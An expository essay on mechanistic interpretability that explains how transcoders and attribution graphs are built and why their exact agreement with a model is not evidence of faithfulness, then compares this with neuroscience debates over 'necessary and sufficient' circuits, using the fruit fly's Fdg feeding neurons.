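# Judging the faithfulness of interpretability replacement models by neuroscience's validation standards

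## How a replacement model is built and what its circuit graphs claim

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how neural networks compute their outputs by examining the numbers inside a network as well as its inputs and outputs. Language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text, and many of their internal numbers are hard to interpret individually. Researchers therefore often build a replacement model by swapping the original network's least readable layers for approximations whose parts are easier to label. They then trace the computation through the replacement model and draw an attribution graph, which shows how its parts influenced one another between the prompt and the answer.

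A replacement model can match the original network's outputs but compute them by different steps. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the two models use the same steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Chris Olah, 2025) uses sorting to illustrate the problem. A program can sort a list by swapping neighbours that are out of order until none remain, or by splitting the list in half, sorting each half and merging the two. Both methods return the same list, so an engineer who saw only the results could not tell which one had run, and a description of the merging steps would be false of the program that swapped neighbours.

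### Layers, neurons and features

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream for each token position in the text. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it, so after any layer the vector equals the token's starting vector, called its embedding, plus the outputs of all the layers so far. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this additive structure as central because it lets researchers split a computation into separate contributions.

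Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention layers as moving information between positions and MLP layers as processing information within a position. Each attention layer has several heads. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights for how much to draw from each earlier position, and applies a fixed matrix to what it draws. An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by one matrix to get the inputs to thousands of neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each input, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get its output. Before each layer, a normalization step divides the residual stream vector by a number that depends on the vector's size.

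Many neurons in an MLP layer are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds strongly to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units for explaining the layer. The usual explanation for this is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. Researchers therefore look for better units, called features, which are active on few tokens and which a person can often label ("the word *digital*", "an acronym is in progress").

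The first popular tool for finding features was the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a vector at one point in the network as a sum of a few features. It does not describe how an MLP layer turns one vector into another, so a researcher who wants to trace a connection from a feature before the layer to a feature after it still has to go through an unmanageable number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

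### Training a transcoder

Researchers train a transcoder, a wide, sparse layer, to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so that a few labelled features replace thousands of neurons. Others had already proposed the idea when *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) turned it into a working method on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also used transcoders to make the path from feature to feature strictly linear.

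Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders to minimize a loss with two terms. The first is the squared difference between the MLP layer's output and the transcoder's. The second is a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. They named the first term "faithfulness loss", which has since caused some confusion because it measures only whether the outputs match. A transcoder could bring this term to zero on every training example and still compute the outputs differently from the MLP layer.

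Looking back on 2024, Olah writes that he had underappreciated how radical the change from autoencoders to transcoders was. An autoencoder models a representation, and at worst its features describe a vector's contents awkwardly. Because a transcoder models a computation, it can have clean features and low error on ordinary text while getting from input to output by a different mechanism from the original model's. That mechanism may behave differently on unusual text.

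Each transcoder of the 2024 type belongs to one layer, and its features write only to that layer's output. This is a per-layer transcoder (PLT). Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, reported preliminary experiments with a different design, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their whole method on it. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ of the original network. The activations of the CLT's features at that layer are

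$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the direction one feature reads. The product gives every feature a single number, its preactivation, and the JumpReLU function passes that number through unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The CLT then estimates the MLP output at layer $\ell$ by adding up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write there:

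$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The decoder matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vector that each feature reading at layer $\ell'$ writes at layer $\ell$. A PLT is the special case that keeps only the term with $\ell' = \ell$. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), which applies the design to image models, calls standard transcoders a degenerate case of CLTs.

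Training minimizes a reconstruction loss plus a sparsity penalty, where $y^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \left\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first sum is the squared error at every layer. In the second, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty on active features, and $c$ sets how sharply the penalty rises with activation. The hyperbolic tangent climbs quickly from zero and then levels off at one, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty approximately counts active features. Without the decoder length, training could reduce the penalty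 by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. Neither sum measures whether the replacement model uses the original network's steps, and the pressure to keep few features active can even favour a shortcut the original network lacks.

CLTs take a lot of compute to train. For a network with 20 MLP layers, a set of PLTs needs 20 decoder matrices and a CLT needs 210. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT of 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours on an H100 (a data-centre processor for AI), and that 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version takes about 3,844 hours. Their own CLTs had up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Most public work on larger open models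 uses PLTs. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs with either kind. It lists PLTs for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion, and CLTs for three models, the largest of which has 20 billion.

A cross-layer dictionary takes more resources but gives shorter circuits. Once a concept has appeared in the residual stream, it often stays there for many layers, and a layer-by-layer method finds it again at each one. Lindsey and colleagues give an example with three concepts, two of which combine to form the third over a few layers. Separate dictionaries for each layer produce 13 features connected by many arrows, most of which only show that a concept persisted. A cross-layer dictionary would ideally need only three features. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that a causal description that skips the intermediate layers probably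 differs from what happens in the underlying model, which does use those layers.

### From transcoder to local replacement model

Once a transcoder is trained, researchers can build the replacement model by running the original network with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's estimate. Attention layers work as before, recomputing their patterns from whatever input they receive. The transcoder was trained only on inputs from the original network, but in the replacement model its inputs contain the errors of earlier layers, and these errors compound. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, which is how well the transcoder's output approximates each MLP output, from replacement, which is how well the substituted network approximates the original as a whole. Replacement is a much harder test. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement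 model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts.

A circuit is hard to trust if it comes from a model that gives a different answer half the time, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which is specific to one prompt. They run the original network on the prompt and record every attention pattern, every normalization denominator (the number by which the network divides the residual stream) and every MLP output. They then rerun the computation with the transcoder's features in place of the neurons, holding the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values. At each layer and position they add an error term, a constant vector equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's estimate. The local replacement model's activations and outputs then equal the original's exactly on that prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies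 the technique to image generators, reports the same agreement up to rounding error.

Freezing also makes the effects of features on one another simpler to calculate. A transformer's nonlinear parts are its attention patterns, normalization and MLP neurons. Once the patterns and normalization denominators are constants and features have replaced the neurons, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold. As long as the same features stay active, every effect of one feature on another can be calculated by multiplying and adding. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the network attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues later extended the method to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

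### What an edge means

An attribution graph has four types of node. Input nodes represent the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Each feature node represents a feature active at a particular token position. Output nodes represent candidate next tokens; by default, *circuit-tracer* includes the most likely ones until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Error nodes represent the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They have outgoing edges, because that part also affects later layers, but they have no incoming edges or labels.

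An edge is the direct effect of one node on another in the local replacement model. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, its value is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight, the amount by which the target's preactivation would change for each unit of source activation. Nobody trained the virtual weight as such. It follows from the decoder vectors of the source, the encoder vector of the target, and the route between them:

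$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the source and target read, and $J$ is a Jacobian, a matrix whose entries measure how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. This one covers the original network between the two layers, with MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators held constant. Only the residual stream and the fixed matrices of the attention heads remain in it, so the result is a direct effect that excludes contributions passing through a third feature. The formula takes what the source writes at each layer, carries it forward to the target, and measures how much of it lies along the direction the target reads. For a PLT the sum has a single term. If the source and target are also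 at the same position and the path between them passes through no attention head, the virtual weight is the dot product of a decoder vector and an encoder vector, the form Dunefsky and colleagues derived in 2024.

In an invented example, the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the target is a layer 3 feature, active at the last position, that a researcher has labelled "say Paris". A "France" feature in layer 1 has activation 4. It writes at layers 1 and 2, and attention carries those writes to the last position, where they add 0.3 and 0.2 to the target's preactivation per unit of the "France" feature's activation. The virtual weight is therefore 0.5, and the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. A "capital" feature has activation 2 and a virtual weight of 0.75, so its edge is 1.5. An error node contributes another 0.5. The target's preactivation is the sum of its incoming edges, 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4.0.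 This exceeds its threshold of 1, so its activation is also 4.0. If its virtual weight on the output "Paris" is 1.5, it raises that token's logit (the score from which the network computes the token's probability) by 6.0.

The graph predicts that silencing the "France" feature lowers the target's preactivation from 4.0 to 2.0. This is still above the threshold, so the target's push towards "Paris" halves to 3.0. If the "capital" feature is silenced as well, only the error node's 0.5 remains, so the target falls below its threshold and the push disappears. Both predictions are true of the local replacement model by arithmetic, but they are hypotheses about the original network, which does not contain the "France" and "say Paris" features as separate parts.

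### Pruning and grouping

Real graphs are too large to read, because about a hundred features or more are active at each position and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune them by influence on the output. Their algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$ sums the strengths of all paths between any two nodes. The algorithm ranks the nodes by their total influence on the outputs, keeps the top ones up to a cumulative threshold of 80%, and then prunes the remaining edges with a threshold of 98%.

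In the example, the edges into "say Paris" become 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. Excluding the input tokens, "say Paris" accounts for 50% of the total influence, "France" for 25%, "capital" for about 19% and the error node for about 6%. A strict 80% cut would keep the first two and delete "capital", although silencing that feature would remove more than a third of the input to "say Paris". In a graph with thousands of nodes, the cut removes much smaller contributors, but many more of them. Because the method takes absolute values, an edge that suppresses a feature counts towards influence in the same way as one that excites it.

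At the default settings, pruning cuts nodes by a factor of about 10 and edges by a factor of about 500, while reducing the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. On one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues kept 55 nodes at a threshold of 80% and 236 at 95%. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to balance keeping important paths against keeping the graph readable.

In the last stage, a researcher reads the texts on which each feature is active, labels the feature by hand, and groups features with similar roles into a supernode, which appears as one box. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word starting with D, and all three features excite the same later features, so the published diagram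 shows them as a single box. The diagram's main path runs from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying their first letters in the right places, and then to "say DAG". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) offers a clustering technique to reduce the manual work. Like the manual method, it starts from a finished graph.

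### Why exact agreement is not evidence

A local replacement model matches the original network exactly because of how researchers build it, so it is easy to read too much into the match. Both models start from the same embeddings. At the first layer, attention uses the recorded pattern and so produces the recorded output. The transcoder estimates the MLP's output, and the error term adds whatever the estimate misses. The residual stream leaving the layer therefore equals the original's, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

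This argument holds even if the transcoder is poor. Suppose an MLP layer's output, simplified to one number, is 10 on some prompt. A trained transcoder that estimates 7 gets an error term of 3, and an untrained one with random weights that estimates −40 gets an error term of 50. Adding the error term gives exactly 10 in both cases. The graph from the random transcoder would be mostly error nodes and noise, but its final output would still match the original model's exactly.

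The local replacement model differs from the original only when the input or an activation changes. Suppose a layer's input rises from 2 to 3 and its output in the original model rises from 10 to 16. The trained transcoder's estimate rises from 7 to 8 and the error term stays fixed at 3, so the local replacement model gives 11. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away. The comparison is slightly generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches a function's slope as well as its value, whereas the error terms guarantee only the value. The graph's edges represent slopes that come from the transcoder, and these are right only if training happened to make them so.

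Better reconstruction would shrink the error terms but would not prove that the replacement model is faithful. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT with zero error on its training data could still have learned a different function, and that the difference would appear on inputs unlike those data. Barez and colleagues list among the field's standard pitfalls the assumption that low reconstruction error shows that the replacement captures the original's computation. They also caution that the network does not necessarily use a feature just because it has a clear human meaning.

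Olah gives a reason to expect the divergence to be limited, which is that a transcoder has to reproduce the network's state after every layer, using only one nonlinear step each time. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after each step would probably be the same program. The argument is good for PLTs, although Olah also constructs a case where a single transcoder layer diverges anyway. It is weaker for CLTs. A CLT also has to match every layer's output, but it can produce the output of layer 10 from a feature it computed at layer 1, skipping a chain of steps that the original network carried out in between.

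### Two gaps and three criteria

A published circuit usually describes a short chain of steps in which the model computes X, which leads to Y, which causes it to output Z. There are two gaps between this description and the network it describes.

One source of error lies between the graph and the researcher's account of it. Labelling, grouping and pruning can each go wrong even if the graph describes the original network perfectly. Addition allows an unusually clean test of labels, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found numerous mistakes in the labels they had written from ordinary text examples. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They ask how much worse the errors must be for features representing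 dozens of shades of refusal, where no such check exists.

Boxes can also hide how fragmented the features are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, as a real "say *during*" feature would be. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes "rhymes with *-ayed*" features that help the Qwen-3 models complete rhyming couplets, but notes that the models represent this rhyme through separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. Such a label can be a fair summary, but it is the researcher's, and someone has to check it against the graph.

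The other gap lies between the graph and the original network. The graph describes the local replacement model, with its features, frozen patterns and error terms. Even if a researcher labeled every node correctly and pruned nothing, the graph would still describe this model rather than the network people use. It contains no information about how the original network would respond to a change, so closing the gap takes experiments on that network, chiefly inhibiting or exciting features there and comparing the results with predictions from the graph.

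Ameisen and colleagues propose three criteria for judging their graphs, which apply differently to the two gaps. One of them, interpretability, is how well people understand what the features mean. It concerns the gap between story and graph, and assessing it remains largely subjective. The researchers use language models to help score features but leave readers to judge whether the supernodes make sense.

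Sufficiency is the extent to which the graph accounts for the model's behaviour. One measure is how closely the replacement model's outputs agree with the original's, and another is the share of influence that comes from features instead of error nodes. High sufficiency rules out a graph that explains almost nothing, but it cannot distinguish two sorting programs that produce the same output by different methods. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure sufficiency for the simplified diagrams in their case studies, which are the ones most readers remember, because these diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem" in a sum.

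A graph is mechanistically faithful to the extent that the original network actually uses the mechanisms it shows. Ameisen and colleagues relate faithfulness to necessity, the requirement that a behaviour fail when a component is removed. They consider necessity too narrow because several mechanisms often work in parallel, so removing one may leave the answer unchanged. Instead, they perturb the local replacement model and the original network in the same way and compare the downstream effects. The result depends on which perturbations are tried, since two systems that agree on a few can differ on others. Ideally, according to Ameisen and colleagues, a researcher should be able to predict from the graph how perturbing any feature, at any layer, would affect any other feature.

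## What neuroscientists mean by a necessary or sufficient circuit

Neuroscientists have long used the kind of perturbation test that Ameisen and colleagues propose. A neuron may fire whenever an animal eats without helping to cause the eating, so researchers silence or activate parts of the nervous system and watch what the animal does. If the behaviour fails without a component, they call the component necessary. If activating the component produces the behaviour, they call it sufficient. This use of "sufficient" assumes that the rest of the animal is working normally, so it differs from the sufficiency of an attribution graph. Neuroscientists disagree about what they can conclude from calling a component necessary or sufficient.

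### The command-neuron criteria

The standard grew out of work on crayfish in the early 1960s. In C. A. G. Wiersma's laboratory at Caltech, Kazuo Ikeda stimulated neurons one by one and found some that started or stopped the rhythm of the swimmerets, the small limbs under the abdomen. He named them command neurons, as *Acute Genetic Manipulation of Neuronal Activity* recounts. Others soon used the term for almost any neuron that evoked a movement when stimulated.

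Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss had a particular reason to object. They were studying a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* that looked like an ideal command neuron because of its many connections, but stimulating it never produced a behaviour and only modified activity that was already under way. Other researchers began to call it a command neuron anyway. In *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990), Kupfermann and Weiss recalled that some of the audience at their departmental seminar thought a better definition was a waste of time.

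Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, proposed that a command neuron is one that is both necessary and sufficient for initiating a given behaviour. They listed three tests:

- Recording: establish how the neuron responds while the animal receives a given stimulus and carries out a well-specified behaviour.
- Removal: take the neuron away and show that the stimulus no longer elicits the response (necessity).
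- Activation: fire the neuron in its normal pattern and show that the complete behaviour occurs (sufficiency).

A pair of neurons in the fruit fly *Drosophila* shows what each test contributes. In *A single pair of interneurons commands the Drosophila feeding motor program*, Flood, Iguchi and colleagues (2013) used temperature-sensitive channels to activate different neurons in each of 835 fly lines. Flies from one line made feeding movements when the chamber warmed up. The researchers then activated random subsets of that line's neurons in 1,243 flies and traced the effect to a single pair, one neuron on each side, which they named Fdg, for "feeding".

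They recorded from these neurons using a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. When they put sugar solution on the mouthparts of starved flies, the mouthparts opened and the Fdg neurons lit up. Neither happened in fed flies. The recording shows that Fdg activity depends on both food and hunger, as a cause of feeding should. It cannot show that the activity causes anything, because a neuron that only received a copy of the feeding command would light up at the same time.

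For the removal test, Flood and colleagues killed Fdg neurons with a laser. When both were killed, starved flies no longer extended the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, in response to sugar. When only one was killed, they extended it towards the undamaged side. So under these conditions, the response depended on these neurons. Removal alone would not show that they carry the command, because feeding would also fail if they only kept the motor neurons ready to respond.

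Finally, the researchers warmed a single Fdg neuron with an infrared laser. The fly extended its proboscis towards that neuron's side and began to pump as if swallowing, although it had no food. In a freely moving fly that strongly expressed the channel in only one Fdg neuron, warming the animal produced all eight movements of the natural feeding sequence, from bending the forelegs to raising the body again. This shows that there is a causal path from the neuron to the behaviour, but not whether a fly uses that path when it eats normally. The recording and removal experiments are needed to address that question.

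Even this example does not quite meet the 1978 wording. Kupfermann and Weiss required the experimenter to fire the neuron in its normal pattern, but Flood and colleagues did not match the heating to the neuron's natural firing. Killing one Fdg neuron also distorted the response without abolishing it, so neither neuron is strictly necessary by itself. Kupfermann and Weiss used the term "command system" for such cases, where a group of neurons passes the tests as a whole although its members fail individually. Its members are "command elements" if each can elicit part of the behaviour, and "modulatory elements" if they only alter what the others produce.

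### The modern tools

Researchers have more ways to remove and activate components than they had in 1978, but they still use them to support the same two claims, that a component is necessary or that it is sufficient.

| Tool | What the researcher does | Claim researchers base on it |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Destroys a region or a cell permanently | Necessity |
| Drug silencing | Injects a drug that suppresses firing in one region, often for hours | Necessity |
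| Optogenetic silencing | Shines light on neurons that carry a light-sensitive inhibitory protein | Necessity at the moment of the behaviour |
| Stimulation | Drives neurons with current, light or heat | Sufficiency |
| Rescue | Disables a gene or cell type, then restores it, often in one place only | Sufficiency of what was restored, if the rest still works |

Researchers can also use rescue to check whether side effects of the removal caused the loss of behaviour. If the behaviour returns when they restore only the missing component, side effects are an unlikely explanation.

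A component can be necessary but not sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour needs several components together. It can also be sufficient but not necessary if parallel mechanisms can produce the behaviour without it. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Several studies had argued that memory retrieval does not need it, yet activating it can be sufficient for retrieval. If removing an area has no effect, then, the area is dispensable under the conditions tested but may still contribute under others.

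### A second study of the fly's feeding neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2022) studied the same neurons as Flood and colleagues, but as part of a larger circuit. In *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*, they used electron microscope images of a whole fly brain to trace the wiring from the sugar-sensing cells of the mouthparts to a motor neuron that extends the proboscis. They found three intermediate layers, with Fdg in the middle one, and then used light to activate or silence individual types of neuron.

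Shiu and colleagues found that stimulating the neurons in Fdg's layer made flies extend the proboscis, which agreed with the earlier work, but their silencing results did not. In the first intermediate layer, silencing any of six types reduced the response to a weak sugar solution (50 millimolar). In the two later layers, silencing any single type they tested had no detectable effect. They had genetic access to two types in the middle layer, and their list of fly lines implies that Fdg was one of them. They attribute the lack of effect to parallel routes from sugar-sensing cells to the motor neuron.

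The recordings differed as well. Fdg did not respond when Shiu and colleagues put sugar on the proboscis, but it responded when they activated sugar-sensing cells with light. They suggest its normal input may come from taste cells in the throat or on the legs.

Flood and colleagues concluded from their ablations that no other neurons could stand in for Fdg, so the two studies do conflict. Sugar concentration is unlikely to explain the difference. The 2013 flies failed to respond to a solution eight times as strong as the one that still worked in 2022, and in the first intermediate layer, the circuit tolerated silencing better with the stronger of two solutions. Technique is a more likely explanation, because a laser kills a cell, whereas light-driven inhibition may leave some activity. Shiu and colleagues also counted a fly as responding if it extended its proboscis at least once in three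 presentations, a measure that could miss a partial loss. Neither study settles whether Fdg is necessary for feeding, so that claim is weaker than the 2013 result suggested, and the circuit is a good test for arguments about what such claims mean.

### The dispute over the words

In formal logic, P is sufficient for Q if Q holds whenever P does, and Q is then necessary for P. For example, being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried. No neuron is sufficient for a behaviour in this sense, because the behaviour also requires muscles and the rest of the nervous system.

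Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, consider this more than a quibble and recommend "indispensable and inducing" instead. One of them, Motojiro Yoshihara, led the 2013 study of the Fdg neurons, and its summary already used "induces" and "essential". Their best argument, as quoted in the blog post *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (Neurocritic, 2018), is that activating one neuron may be enough to trigger an effect without being enough to execute it. A reader who sees "sufficient" may therefore attribute to that neuron what other neurons do downstream.

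They also argue that the phrase "necessary and sufficient" can be too strict. Nature's editorial *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018) reports that they think it has led researchers to deny command status to cells that deserve it, such as the Mauthner cell, which drives a fast escape reflex in fish and amphibians. Neurocritic reports that, by their count, only three neurons meet the true criteria, one each in a lobster, *Aplysia* and *Drosophila*.

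For the Fdg circuit, Yoshihara and Yoshihara's term "inducing" describes the activation result better than "sufficient", because Fdg has to work through premotor and motor neurons that coordinate the movements. Their term "indispensable" is no safer than "necessary", since both are wrong if flies really can respond to sugar with Fdg silent. They also recommend spelling out the limits of each experiment instead of relying on any short phrase, which is more useful here than the new vocabulary.

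Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, defend the established usage. They argue that logicians use "necessary and sufficient" to define classes of objects, whereas geneticists, and later neuroscientists, use it as shorthand for the results of two experiments. "Necessary" means that the process failed when experimenters removed the component's function, and "sufficient" means that the process occurred when they added or increased that function. A biologist who calls a gene sufficient does not mean that it would work alone in a test tube of water. On this reading, replacing "sufficient" with "inducing" would only substitute one shorthand for another.

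Anderson and Sternberg concede a problem with groups of neurons. If researchers silence and activate the same population, different cells within it might account for the two results. They see this problem even in the Fdg work, where activating one neuron started feeding, but feeding stopped only when both neurons were lost. They would call the neurons "necessary and also sufficient, as a population".

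Their reading also removes the contradiction between the two fly studies, at least in principle. One sentence describes what happened when a laser killed both Fdg neurons and the other describes what happened when light inhibited them, so both can be true. But the shorthand omits the details on which the studies differ. A reader who knows only that Fdg is "necessary" would predict the 2022 result wrongly. The defence answers the charge of bad logic, but it works in practice only when writers state the conditions next to the word.

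### Whether control amounts to explanation

In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin (2016) raises an objection that would apply even if everyone agreed on what "necessary" and "sufficient" mean. He argues that researchers who switch a behaviour on and off have learned how to control it, which is different from understanding it. When they say that a circuit is sufficient for a cat to chase a mouse, they have shown that activating the circuit is enough to reproduce the chase in a particular setting. They may still know little about how the chase normally comes about. He also complains that such experiments mainly establish whether a behaviour occurs and reveal little about its structure.

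The Fdg work supports the first point. Even if every result from 2013 holds, the experiments do not explain how two neurons organize the eight coordinated movements and rhythmic pump that make up a fly's feeding. Flood and colleagues state that this remains to be determined. Someone could know that Fdg is necessary and sufficient and still be unable to build even a crude model of feeding.

Gomez-Marin's complaint about structure is less convincing. When Flood and colleagues activated one Fdg neuron, the proboscis extended towards that neuron's side, and when they killed one, it extended towards the opposite side. Each neuron therefore seems to control muscles mainly on its own side. The interventions he criticizes showed this about how the circuit works because the researchers measured the direction of the movement as well as whether it occurred. How much an intervention explains depends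 partly on how much of the result the researcher records and compares with a prediction.

Anderson and Sternberg leave open what counts as understanding but argue that causal tests have to come early, because many things change together in a complex system and researchers can spend years studying a by-product. Circadian rhythm researchers spent years on oscillating genes and proteins that were only readouts of the body clock, until others found the *per* gene, which is central to it. Anderson and Sternberg call tests of necessity and sufficiency "a critical first step, not a solution", which is close to Gomez-Marin's position.

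### Sufficient in which state?

Grace Lindsay makes a more specific criticism in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*. A behaviour depends on many circumstances that are sufficient together but not individually, and researchers almost never know them all. For example, neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust the activity of whole circuits, can change how neurons downstream of a stimulated area respond. An experimenter who does not measure the neuromodulatory state may call an area sufficient when it is sufficient only in that state. A laboratory with a slightly different set-up may then reach the opposite conclusion, even though neither made a mistake.

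Shiu and colleagues tested this claim directly by activating each type of neuron in fed and food-deprived flies and comparing how often the flies extended the proboscis. Activating two types in the first intermediate layer caused extension more often in hungry flies. For Fdg and the others, hunger made no detectable difference. As Grace Lindsay argues, the effect of the same activation can depend on the animal's state, but this dependence varies from neuron to neuron and researchers can measure it.

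Hunger is only one condition that could change the effect of activating Fdg. Shiu and colleagues found a neuron that responds to bitter taste and connects to premotor neurons near the end of the pathway. When they activated bitter- and sugar-sensing cells together, one of those premotor neurons responded much less than it did when they activated sugar-sensing cells alone. Fdg acts upstream of the premotor layer, so bitter taste might well weaken the effect of activating Fdg too. The evidence supports the claim that Fdg activation is sufficient for proboscis extension in both fed and hungry flies, but without the phrase "in both fed and hungry flies", the claim would cover cases the study didn't test.

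Grace Lindsay wants researchers to keep using perturbations and to use the results to build models of the whole system that reproduce the behaviour and how it changes. Such a model would have to predict which activations depend on hunger, which is much harder than labelling each neuron sufficient or insufficient.

### Specificity and double dissociation

A component can be necessary for a behaviour because it is necessary for nearly everything. Anderson and Sternberg discuss an example from the Yoshiharas, in which an animal loses the neurons that control its leg movements and then stops fighting. The neurons are necessary for aggression, but only because the animal has to move properly to fight.

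To control for general damage and heat, Flood and colleagues also targeted LPE neurons, a different type that lies 10 to 20 micrometres from the Fdg neurons. Killing an LPE neuron did not affect the response to sugar, and warming one at the same laser strength did not produce feeding. The effects therefore came from the Fdg neurons. The control does not show that the Fdg neurons are specific to feeding, which would require testing other behaviours after removing them.

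Neuropsychologists, who study patients with brain damage, developed a stricter standard. In a simple dissociation, damage to brain region A impairs task X but spares task Y. This is weak evidence that A is specific to X, because X may simply be harder. Suppose both tasks draw on one general resource, with X needing 80 units and Y needing 50. If an injury reduces the supply from 100 units to 60, the patient can still do Y but not X, even though no part of the brain is dedicated to either task.

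A double dissociation adds the reverse case, in which damage to B impairs Y but spares X. The single resource cannot explain this, because at least 80 units would have to remain to spare X, but fewer than 50 to impair Y. The standard treatment is Tim Shallice's *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988). Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington had earlier studied a patient who could repeat only one or two spoken digits but had normal long-term learning. People with severe amnesia show the reverse pattern, with a normal digit span and very poor long-term learning, so difficulty alone cannot explain both.

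Shallice also warned that although separate modules would produce double dissociations, so could other arrangements, such as a continuous region whose ends contribute more to different tasks. A double dissociation shows that two kinds of damage have different effects, but not how the components compute or whether they work independently in a healthy brain.

For the fly, a double dissociation would need a second behaviour that fails without the LPE neurons but survives the loss of Fdg. The LPE control provides only half of the dissociation, because it shows that losing the LPE neurons leaves feeding intact but doesn't show that it impairs anything else.

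### Parts of a mechanism and preconditions

Some things are necessary for a mechanism to work but are not part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* lists water and oxygen as necessary conditions for human life. Similarly, a radio needs a power supply, but the power supply does not explain how the radio selects a station. Anderson and Sternberg draw a related distinction between permissive and instructive causes. Fuel is permissive because a car needs it to move but goes no faster on a full tank than on a half-full one. The accelerator pedal is instructive because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. Removing either one stops the car, so distinguishing them requires an experiment that increases the component's contribution.

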